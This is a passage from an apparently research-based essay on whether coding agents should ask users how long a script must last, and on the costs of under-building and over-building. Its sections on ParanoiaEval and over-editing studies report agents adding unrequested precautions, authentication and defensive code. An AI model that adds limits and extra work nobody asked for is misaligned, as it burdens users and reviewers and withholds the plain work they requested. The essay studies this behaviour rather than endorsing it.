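| Ask for something the user can do | Run the tests and share the output | What would happen after a redesign | Which folder does the stock system import from? | What if the marketplace changes its format? |

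They then trained CLARITI, a model with 8 billion parameters, to ask better questions. They rewarded it equally for avoiding questions that the issue already answered, avoiding stock or repeated questions, asking for information that the full issue contained, and focusing on the kinds of information that most affected success. They tested it on 250 shortened issues.

| Who asked | Tasks solved | Questions per task | Answerable questions |
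|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 22.4% | 0 | |
| GPT-5 nano | 29.6% | 5.2 | 34% |
| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 5.1 | 37% |
| CLARITI, trained without the answerability reward | 24.4% | 2.5 | 34% |
| CLARITI | 36.8% | 3.0 | 37% |
| Nobody, but the agent had the full issue | 41.6% | 0 | |

CLARITI leads GPT-5 by three tasks out of 250, so the two are best described as tied, though CLARITI asked two fewer questions per task. On one issue, GPT-5 asked only unanswerable questions and CLARITI asked nothing, which was the better choice.

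Vijayvargiya and colleagues trained one version without the answerability reward, and they conclude from its results that unanswerable questions harm the agent by cluttering its context. Their data make that doubtful, because GPT-5 nano's questions were answerable just as often as that version's, and the agent still solved 29.6% of the tasks after GPT-5 nano asked its questions. Something besides the share of answerable questions must have changed in training.

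The number of questions is also a rough measure of how much work the user must do to answer them. In one example, GPT-5 nano's request for the build workflow, the exact commands, any custom scripts and each step from source text to PDF counted as a single question. CLARITI asked for a screenshot, a short example and the software versions.

In these experiments, GPT-5 played the user and could see the full issue when answering questions. Real people are less cooperative. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave the same 165 customer-service tasks to 451 people and 31 simulated users. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with real people and up to 77.8% with simulated users. The simulated users tended to volunteer more details and complain less. Zhou and colleagues caution that this gap may not carry over to coding.

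A question counted as answerable only if the full issue contained the answer, so we can learn little from the 37% figure about what the issue's author knew. "Will you still need this next year?" would usually count as unanswerable, even if the author could answer it at once. The paper also isn't a guide to what people tend to leave out, because its table and text give the figures for missing error details and missing expected behaviour the opposite way round.

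### How often agents ask in practice

Anthropic examined 500,000 Claude Code sessions and found that Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. It also stopped to ask more often than users interrupted it. The company cautions that Claude may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments, and that features such as Plan Mode may affect the figures.

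Complexity is a poor guide to when an agent should ask, as it was for Kiro's session types. An agent that asks only about complicated work will tend not to ask about the nightly merge.

When Claude stopped, it offered a choice between approaches in 35% of cases and sought to clarify a vague or incomplete request in 13%. Claude sorted the cases, so the boundary between these groups is uncertain, and the larger one may include some questions about lifespan. For example, the answer to "Should I write a single script or set up a scheduled job with a database?" depends on how long the merge will be used, but the owner has to choose a design instead of giving a fact about the shop.

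### What users know about lifespan

The shop owner knows when the meeting is, who will be there, and whether the warehouse gets a copy of the table, but will find it harder to predict whether people will want the table every week.

An agent can get better evidence by asking about the past. The owner can answer "Did you merge these files by hand last month?" in one word. If the owner has merged them every month since spring, the script will probably run again in November, even if the owner says they need it only once. If the marketplace account is three weeks old, nobody knows yet whether the merge will recur, and the agent should accept "I don't know" as an answer.

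Most owners don't know what "robust" involves, but they can probably answer "If the file were wrong one morning, who would notice first, and how soon?" If the accountant would spot it within the hour, a plain error message may be enough. If customers would find out when the wrong parcels arrived, the script needs to stop before the file reaches the warehouse.

Novices may also take the question itself as a hint. If an agent asks whether the script should handle missing columns, a beginner learns that columns can go missing and that careful people prepare for it, and will very likely say yes. The two-answer format used by Zheng and colleagues helps because each answer came with a benefit and a drawback. For the merge, a beginner who knows no programming could weigh "Just once: ready now, but it may break if a file changes" against "Every night: it will warn you about problems, but you'll need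 to set up email and read a page of notes".

People who build things for an employer often can't say how long the work must last because somebody else will decide. An assistant at the phone desk who asks for merged orders may not know whether the owner wants them for a meeting or for the warehouse. If pressed, the assistant has reasons to slant the answer, since calling the work permanent protects them from blame if it breaks, and calling it temporary gets it finished sooner. A junior employee who asks an AI for half a page on a supplier's contract is in the same position when the manager will decide whether to file it.

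Finding out then means interrupting a second person and waiting for a reply, which can easily take longer than the merge. The agent can make this easier by writing a message for the assistant to forward, such as "Is the merged order file just for Thursday, or will the warehouse use it?" While waiting, the agent can build the version suggested earlier for an owner who doesn't know yet.

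## How often work meant to be thrown away is kept

When the shop owner says the merge is "just for tonight", the agent learns what the owner intends, which may not be what happens. The agent can rely on that answer if people nearly always throw such scripts away. But if they often keep them, even a sincere answer is a poor guide to how long the script will be used, and asking is worth less than it seems. In the earlier example, asking would be worth 6 minutes instead of 18.

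The agent needs to know what share of "just for tonight" scripts people still depend on later. With the usual figures, it should believe the owner only if that share is below about 8%. Above that, the agent would do just as well to always write robust scripts without asking. If a kept script typically causes one hour of trouble instead of four, the limit rises to 25%.

Nobody seems to have measured what share of work meant to be thrown away is kept. Researchers have measured what happens to several related kinds of code, some more like the shop's script than others.

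### Agent code that projects accept

The largest data sets show how soon developers change an agent's code after accepting it. GitClear, a company that analyses code changes, reported that developers were reverting or rewriting more lines within two weeks as AI assistants spread. Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Will It Survive?*, tested whether agents' code is "disposable" in this sense. They followed 648,959 lines that 2,794 merged pull requests had added to 215 open-source repositories until the end of 2025, and recorded when somebody first changed or deleted each line.

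The result is a hazard ratio, which compares how quickly two groups reach some event. A ratio of 1 means developers change agents' lines and human lines at the same rate, and a ratio below 1 means they change agents' lines later. With each pull request weighted equally, the ratio was 0.83, so at any given moment developers were about 17% less likely to change an agent's still-untouched line than a human one in the same repository. By the end of 2025, they had changed 28.0% of agents' lines and 34.5% of human ones.

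The difference took time to appear, with a ratio of 1.01 in the first two weeks and 0.65 after 90 days. The difference came mainly from Copilot and Codex, whose work a developer starts and reviews. For Devin, a more autonomous agent, the ratio was 0.95, and a gap that small could easily be chance. When every line had the same weight, a few very large pull requests dominated the data and the overall difference was no longer significant.

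In a November 2026 follow-up, *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, the same team (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) varied nine such choices and ran 88 analyses of the same projects. For the supervised agents, 42 of 44 estimated hazard ratios were below 1, though only 24 were significant, and Copilot accounted for most of the effect. For Devin, changing a single choice could reverse the result. The table gives Devin's hazard ratios from comparisons across all the repositories.

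| Choice | One option | Another option |
|---|---|---|
| What to count | Each line: 0.90 | Each block of neighbouring lines: 1.56 |
| How to follow a line through later versions | By its identity, even if it moves: 1.29 | By its line number: 0.99 |
| Which pull requests to include | Those with at least five months of history: 0.90 | Those with at least eight months: 1.70 |

The eight-month rule has such a large effect because it excludes one pull request that contains about 42% of Devin's lines, few of which anyone had changed.

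How researchers calculate uncertainty matters just as much. Lines in one repository tend to change together, such as when somebody reformats a whole file. If researchers treat every line as independent, 15 of 22 analyses across repositories show developers changing Devin's code sooner than human code. Only 3 do if researchers allow for lines changing together, about as many as when they shuffle the labels at random. Comparisons within the same repositories show no difference for Devin, but only 31 repositories contain both kinds of code, so these comparisons would miss any difference smaller than about threefold.

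An agent therefore has no good reason to assume that developers will soon rewrite its accepted work. But these studies provide little evidence about throwaway scripts. They included only code that a maintainer had agreed to merge, from repositories with a licence, a published release or version tag, and at least two contributors. Nearly all of that code was presumably meant to last, and a script on the shop owner's laptop would not have been included.

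Much agent code also disappears before anyone could merge it. In *SWE-chat* (2026), a data set of real sessions with coding agents, 59.4% of the code that agents wrote reached a user's commits, and 65.0% did in vibe-coding sessions. The agents rewrote the rest or the users discarded it.

Changes to a line also don't reliably show whether anyone uses it. A scheduled script can run for years without an edit, and editing a line even suggests somebody still cares about the program.

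### Prototypes that stay in use

At a hackathon, teams quickly build something to present at the end of the event, and most don't expect to continue working on it. Mahmoud, Dey and colleagues (2022), in *One-off Events?*, traced code from 22,183 hackathon projects. Of the 581,579 code files that teams wrote during the events, 28.8% later turned up in other projects. The researchers counted only exact copies, so they missed any file that someone changed before reusing it.

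In a survey of 178 participants whose code other projects had reused and 120 whose code had not been reused, both groups generally said they were unlikely to continue their projects. The difference between the groups was too small to rule out chance, so participants' intentions to continue gave little indication of whether others would reuse their code.

This is the best evidence that people can be wrong when they sincerely say "we're done with this", but it doesn't mean that 29% of throwaway scripts become nightly jobs. Only about 5% of the code files in the hackathon repositories dated from after the event, so most of the original projects stopped, though other projects reused some of their code. More than half of the reused files appeared only in other small projects, and just 9% appeared in large ones. Hackathon teams also publish their code, which makes copying easy. In the shop, the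 equivalent would be an accountant taking the lines that rename the "buyer" column and copying them into another script. That matters less than the warehouse using the merged file to ship parcels.

Deng, Fan and Meng (2026), in *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications*, collected 9,041 applications on GitHub written almost entirely by Claude Code or Lovable, a website-building tool. For half of them, the first and last commits were at most 8.4 days apart. About 11% had a working public link.

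Deng and colleagues then examined 200 of the live web applications and found 1,186 security weaknesses. They traced 50 of these to code with comments marking it as temporary or unfinished, and another 174 to shortcuts taken to make a demonstration work. In one application, the sign-in code had the note "For now, just log them in," with password checking to be added later.

So temporary code does reach the public, but the study can't show how often. The researchers looked for weaknesses only in live applications, so they didn't count shortcuts fixed before launch or abandoned demos. Some of the live links may lead to demos that nobody uses, while code developed over a short period may stay in use for a long time. The researchers also excluded repositories with fewer than ten commits, which would remove most scripts like the shop's.

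Surveys haven't shown how often throwaway work is kept. Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe (2026) questioned 162 people who vibe code for *From Prompting to Verification*, split equally among professional developers, novices and people with no programming background. They asked about motives, habits and checking only once, so the answers don't show what became of the projects.

The wider literature has the same weakness. *Vibe Coding in Software Development* (Siddeeq, Waseem and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 266 academic and practitioner sources. People reported using vibe coding more often for prototypes than for production software, but there was little evidence on what they used it for. Only 58 of the 146 sources directly about the practice were empirical studies or tool evaluations. Siddeeq and colleagues call for research on safeguards, long-term maintainability and production use. An owner deciding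 whether a prototype is ready for the warehouse will find plenty of advice, but apparently no tested rule.

### Code its authors called temporary

Programmers sometimes write comments such as "HACK: temporary workaround" in their own code. Researchers call this self-admitted technical debt. As with the owner's "just for tonight", the programmer says while writing the code that it shouldn't stay as it is, and researchers can later check whether it did.

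Selvanayagam, Ghaleb and Abdellatif (2026), in *Self-Admitted Technical Debt in LLM Software*, tracked comments in which developers admitted technical debt in 477 Python projects. They split the projects into software built around language models, other machine-learning software, and software with neither. Developers had removed 49–56% of the comments, depending on the group, and the median comment lasted 401 to 776 days.

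Other estimates vary widely. *Wait For It* (2019) cites an earlier study in which developers removed most such comments, with median times to removal of 18 to 172 days. An analysis of 159 projects, cited in *Self-Admitted Technical Debt in Scientific Software* (2026), found that developers eventually removed about 57%. *Evidence is All We Need* (2024), which looked at individual functions, reports that developers never resolved over 60% of cases and took more than 1,000 days to resolve a fifth of the rest. Programmers were still copying one "FIXME" note from 2002 twenty years later, and *Quantifying and Characterizing Clones of Self-Admitted Technical Debt in Build Systems* (2024) counts 5,413 copies of it in 237 repositories.

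Overall, roughly half of these admissions seem to stay in the code, often for a year or more. They are only a rough measure of how much temporary work is kept. When Selvanayagam and colleagues checked 377 of the comments their software had flagged, 44% did not admit any debt. Developers can also leave a comment in place after fixing the code, or delete it without fixing anything.

The same paper's removal rate for the first such comment in a file, under 5%, is probably best ignored. It would suggest that early shortcuts are nearly permanent. But combined with the paper's totals for projects without machine learning, it would also mean that developers removed about 7,800 later comments, when only about 4,400 existed. The rate and the totals must come from different ways of counting.

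The bigger problem for the shop is that these are temporary pieces of lasting programs. A hack in a program that thousands of people use stays because the program stays, but a script written in one evening isn't part of a lasting program. The share of such scripts that are kept could be well below half and still be above 8%.

How often temporary work is kept also seems to depend heavily on who does it. *Further Investigation of the Survivability of Code Technical Debt Items* (2020) used automatic tools to find poorly structured code. About 14% of the cases at one company lasted 100 days, compared with 99% at another. For AI-written code, *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (2026) reports that 22.7% of the problems tools found were still in the latest version, though many had been introduced only a few months earlier. An agent that works for the same owner for a year would learn more from that owner's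 old scripts than from these figures.

### Polished prototypes and disposable software

AI could make people keep more of what they meant to throw away, or less. Cito and Bork give the argument for more. Customers and managers have long been tempted to treat a prototype as finished once it looks finished. A prototype built with AI can also take payments and serve real users. People can put it online within hours, which removes the pause in which a team used to decide whether to strengthen it first. Cito and Bork call the result a "prototype in disguise". Their example is Leonel Acevedo, who has no technical background and went from an idea to a live service with paying customers in days.

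The survey by Fawzy and colleagues complicates their claim that makers without technical training assume software is sound if it runs. All three groups recognised that AI-written code has limitations and judged its quality in broadly similar ways, but they differed in how often they checked it. About 45% of the professionals said they always checked the code before using it, and the only respondents who said they never did had no programming background. The shop owner may therefore know that the script has weak points without being able to find them.

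The opposing argument is that software becomes disposable when making it again takes almost no effort. If an agent can write the merge in a minute, the owner has little reason to save, find and repair last month's script. Describing the job again is simpler and produces a new script that fits this month's files. *Disposable Implementations* applies the same idea to whole programs.

The two arguments predict different things. If polish leads people to keep prototypes, researchers should find more demos in live use, with few changes between demo and launch and "temporary" comments still in place. If regeneration makes code disposable, they should find people replacing whole files instead of editing them, and old scripts that were run only once.

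The data from Deng and colleagues fit both arguments so far. Live applications contained demo shortcuts, which fits the first, and nearly nine in ten applications had no working public link, which fits the second. In the studies by Rahman and colleagues, agents' merged code was not replaced quickly, though maintainers of established projects are the people least likely to treat code as disposable. The review *Vibe Coding* (2026) finds no data set that shows when a vibe-coded program becomes cheaper to replace than to maintain.

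Both could also be right. Suppose people make ten times as many scripts as before, and the share they keep falls from 20% to 10%. Each script is then less likely to be kept, so the agent has more reason to believe a user who says a script is "just for tonight". But people end up depending on five times as many scripts that nobody built to last.

The job a script does may need to continue after the script is deleted. Suppose the owner has an agent write a new merge script every month and deletes each one within a day. The accountant's macro still needs the same columns in the same order, and a new script could easily change them. The format of the merged file therefore has to last, and the agent can't learn about it by asking whether the script is throwaway.

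### Asking what would make the user keep it

To answer "Is this throwaway?", the owner has to predict whether the work will be kept, and hackathon teams were not good at predicting that. An agent can instead ask "What would make you keep this?", which leads the owner to imagine how the plan could change. The owner might say "if the warehouse likes having one list" or "if we're still selling on the marketplace at Christmas". The owner, or sometimes the agent, can recognise either event when it happens.

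Programmers already do something similar. *Automated Identification of On-hold Self-admitted Technical Debt* (2020) describes comments about hacks that must stay until some outside event, such as a bug fix in another program. Selvanayagam and colleagues quote one that reads "TODO: Remove once accelerate is updated", where accelerate is a software library. A tool can check whether the library has been updated, but a comment that says "clean this up later" names no event to check for. "Throwaway unless the warehouse starts using it" is better than "throwaway" because it names such an event.

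The question is still worth asking only if it saves more time than it takes. Suppose 100 owners say "just for tonight" and ten of them will come to depend on the script. An agent that builds robustly for everyone loses an average of 18 minutes per owner. It could instead ask what would make them keep the script, and build robustly only for those who name a likely event. If seven of the ten do so, along with ten of the other 90, the average loss falls to about 9 minutes. If only four of the ten do, it falls to about 16, and a two-minute question isn't worth asking. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody seems to have tried the question on real users.

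The answer is useful even if the agent still writes the quick script, because the agent can make the script check for the event. A script can usually detect that no one is at the keyboard, which is the case when a scheduler starts it. The one-evening merge could therefore stop the first time a scheduler runs it, with a message that it was written for one use and needs checks and an alert before it runs on a schedule. The owner would probably see this while setting up the schedule, before the warehouse relied on the file. If the owner keeps running it by hand instead, the script could print a similar reminder whenever the orders are from a month other than October.

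Cito and Bork suggest reviewing generated software at natural pauses, such as before deployment or when a prototype gains users. An agent that remembers past sessions could do such a review when the owner asks for the same merge a third time. By then it doesn't need to predict whether the task will recur, and it can ask whether the owner would like a version that runs automatically.

For a page on a supplier's contract, the AI could ask, "Would you file this if the call goes well?" If the answer is yes, it can add the date and clause numbers while it has the contract open.

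## What each wrong guess costs, and who pays

The examples so far have assumed that under-building loses 240 minutes and over-building loses 20. Researchers have measured parts of both losses, but rarely by comparing quick and robust versions of the same work. Most studies compare AI-written code with human-written code, so their results apply here only where the AI left out something that robust work would include.

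### Later changes and failures

*Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025), the largest controlled experiment on this question, found that code written with AI help was no harder to extend. Developers added a feature to a Java web application, with or without an AI assistant, and other developers then extended the results without AI. The second group worked about as fast, and wrote code of about the same quality, whichever kind they inherited. But the data date from late 2024, before coding agents were common, and 95% of the 151 participants were professionals who, unlike the shop owner, could correct an assistant's mistakes.

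Code written by agents working alone seems to cause more problems later. In *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (2026), agents did a second task on top of code that either an agent or a person had written for a first one. They did worse on agent-written code more often than on human-written code, with gaps of up to 13.1%. The clearest predictors of these failures were subtle differences in how the earlier code checked its input and handled errors. Input checks and error handling are also much of the difference between the shop's nightly script and the one-evening merge, so this study is probably the closest anyone has come to measuring the harm from under-building.

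Pan (2026), in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, compared 1,996 pairs of runs on the same later tasks. In each pair, one run started from the developers' earlier changes and the other from the agent's own. Agents' success rate was 5.6 percentage points lower when they built on their own work. The main reason was that the inherited code already failed some earlier tests, not that it was harder to change. An agent can avoid many of these failures by rerunning the earlier tests after each change, but a quick script has no earlier tests.

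The harm looks milder in production data. Tran, Lewis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing the Quality Profile of AI-Generated C++ in Production*, analysed 3.52 million code changes at a large technology company. AI-written C++ failed to build about 1.3 times as often as human-written code, but developers reverted it about 10% less often. Over the year, functions written mostly by AI also came to use more computing (about 5%) and memory (about 8%) relative to human-written ones. Reviewers and automated checks, which the shop lacks, evidently caught most of the serious faults.

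*Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) followed 37,623 pull requests from five agents and comparable human contributors for 90 days after merging. No agent's code needed more maintenance per line than human code, and the agents' code overall showed fewer signs of security weaknesses. Developers reverted Codex's changes half as often as human ones, and Devin's 1.3 times as often. Ninety days is too short to detect problems that appear later, such as when a marketplace renames a column in the second year.

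Other results are less favourable. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* finds that AI-written commits introduce more correctness and security problems than they fix. According to *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (2025), projects that adopted the code editor Cursor became about 9% more complex than similar projects, after adjusting for size. Complexity would have to roughly triple to cancel the speed gained, though faster growth adds further complexity.

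*What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo, 2026) reports automatic checks on Claude Opus 4.8's answers to 600 programming tasks. The checks flagged defects in about two-thirds of the answers and security weaknesses in about a third. The researchers had picked tasks that tend to go wrong, so answers to ordinary requests should have fewer problems.

The average loss from AI-written code looks modest when the software is maintained and has competent reviewers. The worst losses have come from software that people put online without competent review.

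### When the missing safeguard protects other people

Deng and colleagues found at least one security weakness in 91% of the 200 live vibe-coded applications they examined, and rated about two-thirds of the weaknesses critical or high. One application, a platform for a healthcare provider, exposed a large volume of customer information because it didn't properly check who could see what. The researchers also mention an official vulnerability record for sites built with Lovable, whose databases let people access other users' data without logging in.

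Prototypes have similar gaps before launch. When Waseem and colleagues ran one security scanner on seven of their own early prototypes, it reported 970 problems, 801 of them high-severity, though some may be false alarms. More than 70% concerned unsafe handling of input, insecure file operations or exposed passwords and keys.

A single wrong setting exposed the live database of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Its founder had said that AI wrote all the code. The security firm Wiz found that anybody could read and change the database, wiwi (2026) reports in *AI批量造App，也在批量埋雷*, an article on the Chinese news site ifeng. The database held private messages between agents, 1.5 million access tokens and 35,000 email addresses. A stranger could have impersonated any agent on the site and rewritten its public posts.

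The same article describes a survey in which another security firm, RedAccess, found about 5,000 publicly accessible items containing sensitive company data, including medical and financial records. The firm's chief executive blamed privacy settings that make applications public by default. Fadilpašić (2026), in *Elon Musk's Grok Build coding agent is leaking*, also blames default options for a leak of confidential data involving xAI's coding agent.

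None of these failures needed time to develop. Strangers can read an unprotected database on the day it goes online, whereas a column name may stay the same for two years.

### Extra work that nobody wanted

The best evidence on over-building comes from *ParanoiaEval* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which uses 200 pairs of programming tasks in which a single fact decides whether a precaution is necessary. In one pair, a project either has or lacks automated checks that run all the tests on every change. An agent that runs all the tests itself duplicates work only if those checks exist. When the deciding fact showed that a precaution was unnecessary, eight models still took it in 11.2–58.7% of runs, depending on the model.

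Twenty experienced developers then reviewed 800 runs that had all completed the task. They would have accepted the output unchanged in 38% of the runs with needless precautions and 78% of the rest. So an agent can do what the user asked and still lose much of the benefit by adding needless precautions.

Nine of the pairs concern one-off or disposable work, where the needless extras include retries, recovery steps and settings files. Luo and colleagues give no separate results for those nine. Across the whole benchmark, needless precautions fell from 54% of runs to 19% when the user had said they accepted the risk, but only from 39% to 30% when the project's files showed that the failure couldn't happen. Telling an agent that the work is "just for tonight" may therefore prevent more over-building than leaving it to infer this from the files, although the two groups of tasks also differed in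 other ways.

A change can be large without being over-built. In *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026) found that agents typically changed 2.33 times as many lines as developers did for the same fix, but 61% of the extra edits were tests and 13% were documentation. They then undid one block of code at a time and reran the tests to see whether the fix still worked. By that measure, 11% of the agents' code blocks were unneeded, compared with about 14% of the developers'. On a stricter check, the agents did slightly worse than the developers.

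The extra tests had some value too, catching 68% of the bugs that Goel and colleagues planted, compared with 46% for the existing tests in the same files. The owner would want them for the nightly merge, but they are wasted, though fairly harmless, on work that only has to last one evening.

Unneeded code is a bigger nuisance, because 89% of the unneeded blocks the researchers checked changed how the program behaved, for example by raising or hiding an error. *Adversarial Review* (2026) describes a case in which extra code made an agent fail its task. An agent asked to add one option to a table-writing tool did it in 24 lines and passed the tests. A second version of the agent had a built-in reviewer, which flagged that somebody might call a related function separately. The agent wrote 32 lines to cover that possibility and failed.

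Such additions seem common when agents' changes are long. *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (2026) used two models to judge why agents' successful changes were longer than the human versions. The models attributed the extra length to work outside the request in 50–65% of cases and to excessive defensive code in 20–30%. Luo and colleagues also cite research in which over-engineering was a leading reason developers reverted agents' code.

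The evidence on over-building is thinner than the evidence on under-building. Most of it comes from benchmarks, and the best human ratings come from 20 people, all developers. Luo and colleagues report each model's total tokens and running time, but not how much of either went to needless precautions. A leaked database can also make the news, while nobody reports on an owner who gives up on a sprawling answer and merges the orders by hand. Counting studies and incidents would therefore make robust work seem better than it is. Short follow-up periods bias the comparison the other way, since few researchers watch a program long enough to see it fail in its third year.

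### Whether an agent can harden the work later

If an agent could turn the one-evening merge into the nightly version in a few minutes, under-building would do much less harm. *ProdPilot* (Khalid, Asif and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does something like this for web applications. The system checks a project against 50 rules, such as keeping passwords out of the code and providing a page that shows whether the service is running. For 28 rules the repair is a fixed template, for 16 the system fills in values from the project, and only the remaining six need a model to write anything.

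The researchers audited 499 public projects and found 7,407 violations, about 15 per project. Of these, 93.5% were of kinds that need no model-written repair. In a separate demonstration, they repaired a small service and then had it tested, online and set up for automatic updates in 82 seconds, not counting the repair.

The 93.5% figure measures whether a standard repair exists, not whether it worked. In a test on 23 sample projects, some of them deliberately broken or unsupported, only eight passed the system's final check. A separate check rejected 25 of the 237 repairs that the system's stand-in for an agent had reported as done. In the first full run on a real project, the repairs raised the score, but the application would no longer start. Khalid and colleagues fixed that fault, but it shows why the shop should run the merge on real orders after any hardening instead of trusting a checklist.

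The rules also cover only what web services have in common. A template can add an error page, but it won't account for the marketplace sometimes sending the same order twice. Deng and colleagues similarly found that prompts asking for production-ready code and coding tools with extra security measures reduced weaknesses but didn't eliminate them.

Khalid and colleagues had agents remove passwords and keys from three projects' histories, and each removal succeeded. Nobody then replaced the passwords and keys with the services that had issued them, so anyone who had copied one could still use it. Other faults also divide into a part that an agent can repair and a part that it can't:

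| Fault in the shop's quick work | What an agent can do later | What it can't undo |
|---|---|---|
| No tests, or untidy code | Write the tests and tidy the code | The time already lost to failures |
| A password in the script | Remove it and help the owner change it | Anything a stranger did with it first |
| Customers' addresses on an open web page | Close the page | Copies that other people have made |
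| Orders overwritten with no backup | Add backups from now on | The lost orders |
| A column order that the accountant's macro relies on | Change the file and the macro together | The dependence itself, which rules out changing the file alone |

Untidy code belongs in the first row partly because agents cope with it reasonably well. *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* (2026) compared clean and messy versions of the same projects on 33 tasks. Cleaner code did not affect whether the agent finished, but it reduced the agent's footprint.

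Easier repair can change which guess is better. At a 10% chance that the script must last, quick work becomes the better choice once the loss from under-building falls from 240 minutes to below 180. An agent that saves somebody an hour of rewriting would make the two choices equal. But the agent can start only after somebody notices the fault. If the script has doubled some orders for three weeks, the rewrite may take five minutes, but the warehouse still has to trace the extra parcels.

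In quick work, an agent can reasonably postpone writing tests and tidying the code, but it has much less reason to postpone backups or limits on who can see customers' details.

### Losses that fall on somebody else

The total number of minutes lost doesn't show who loses them. Suppose the owner loses 60 of the 240 minutes, and the warehouse and customers lose the other 180. At a 10% chance that the script must last, the owner loses an average of 6 minutes with quick work and 18 with robust work, so the owner sensibly prefers quick work. But when everyone's time is counted, quick work loses an average of 24 minutes and is the worse choice. The owner can therefore answer "Is a quick version fine?" honestly and still make a choice that is bad for everyone else.

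Over-building mostly burdens the requester and anyone who has to review the work. At the company that Tran and colleagues studied, AI-written changes drew 1.92 times as many comments that the author had to resolve before submitting, and took 1.19 times as long to merge, compared with other changes. These are raw comparisons, and the AI-written changes were larger, with a median of 89 lines against 33. But reviewers have to read the extra lines whatever the reason for them.

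The harm from under-building comes later and falls on people further from the original work. Rahman and colleagues found that humans made 88.6% of the later modifications to code written by supervised agents, and 85.7% of those to code written by Devin. So when an agent takes a shortcut, a person usually has to deal with it. In the shop, that person might be an employee who joins in year three and never heard the merge described as temporary.

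The owner can accept a risk to their own time, and an employer can choose to leave a script for a future employee to rewrite, although it is fairer to include a note about its weak points. But neither can accept a risk on the customers' behalf.

Robust work can also harm outsiders, because its backups, detailed logs and failure emails may contain customers' addresses. The agent can keep the checks while leaving personal details out of the logs and emails.

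A manager can accept a rough half page of notes on a supplier's contract before a phone call. But if the notes quote the supplier's confidential prices, where the AI saves them matters to the supplier, even if the manager never opens them again.

### Asking about other people when the work is throwaway

Work that the owner says is "just for tonight" may still contain other people's information, or someone may act on the result. The agent should therefore check for both, even after the owner has called the work throwaway.

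The agent can often tell without asking whether the data identifies people, because the order files have columns for names and addresses. It then needs to ask only one question, such as "Will anyone besides you see this table or act on it?" If the answer is no, the agent writes its twenty lines of code and keeps the table in a private folder. If the answer is yes, it adds the safeguards suggested earlier for that use, such as leaving addresses out of a table for a meeting or checking for duplicates before the warehouse ships.

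People who dislike over-building can reasonably object that this question invites unwanted caution. An agent that hears "customers" might add encryption, a login page and a privacy notice to a script needed for one evening. In tests by Luo and colleagues, Claude Opus 5 took needless precautions in 71% of runs where the user had already accepted the risk. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) gives auditors a rubric that counts adding authentication as overeager if the user didn't request it and the agent didn't disclose it. Luo and colleagues also consider it unnecessary to ask a user to reconfirm a settled decision, so an agent shouldn't ask who will use the table if the owner has just explained.

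Setting a limit in advance should help. Luo and colleagues found that when the user's instructions stated how much checking to do, agents exceeded that amount in 26% of runs. When the instructions left the limit out, agents went past the same point in 78%. A product team could apply this by giving the agent a short, closed list for throwaway work that involves other people:

- Keep their details out of public pages and shared folders.
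- Leave the original records unchanged.
- Get the requester's approval before anything ships, pays or deletes.

The first two take at most a line or two of code, and the third applies only if the script does one of those things. They are close to the fixed protections suggested earlier, so the owner's answer mostly determines whether the agent needs anything more. Nobody has tested this list, and the limits in the benchmark came from users, not a product team.

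The agent should also mention what it added. The audit rubric scores undisclosed additions as worse than disclosed ones, and takes into account how reversible an action is and whether it affects outsiders. A note such as "I left customers' addresses out of the table, and can put them back if you need them" takes a few seconds to read, and the owner can reverse the choice with one reply.
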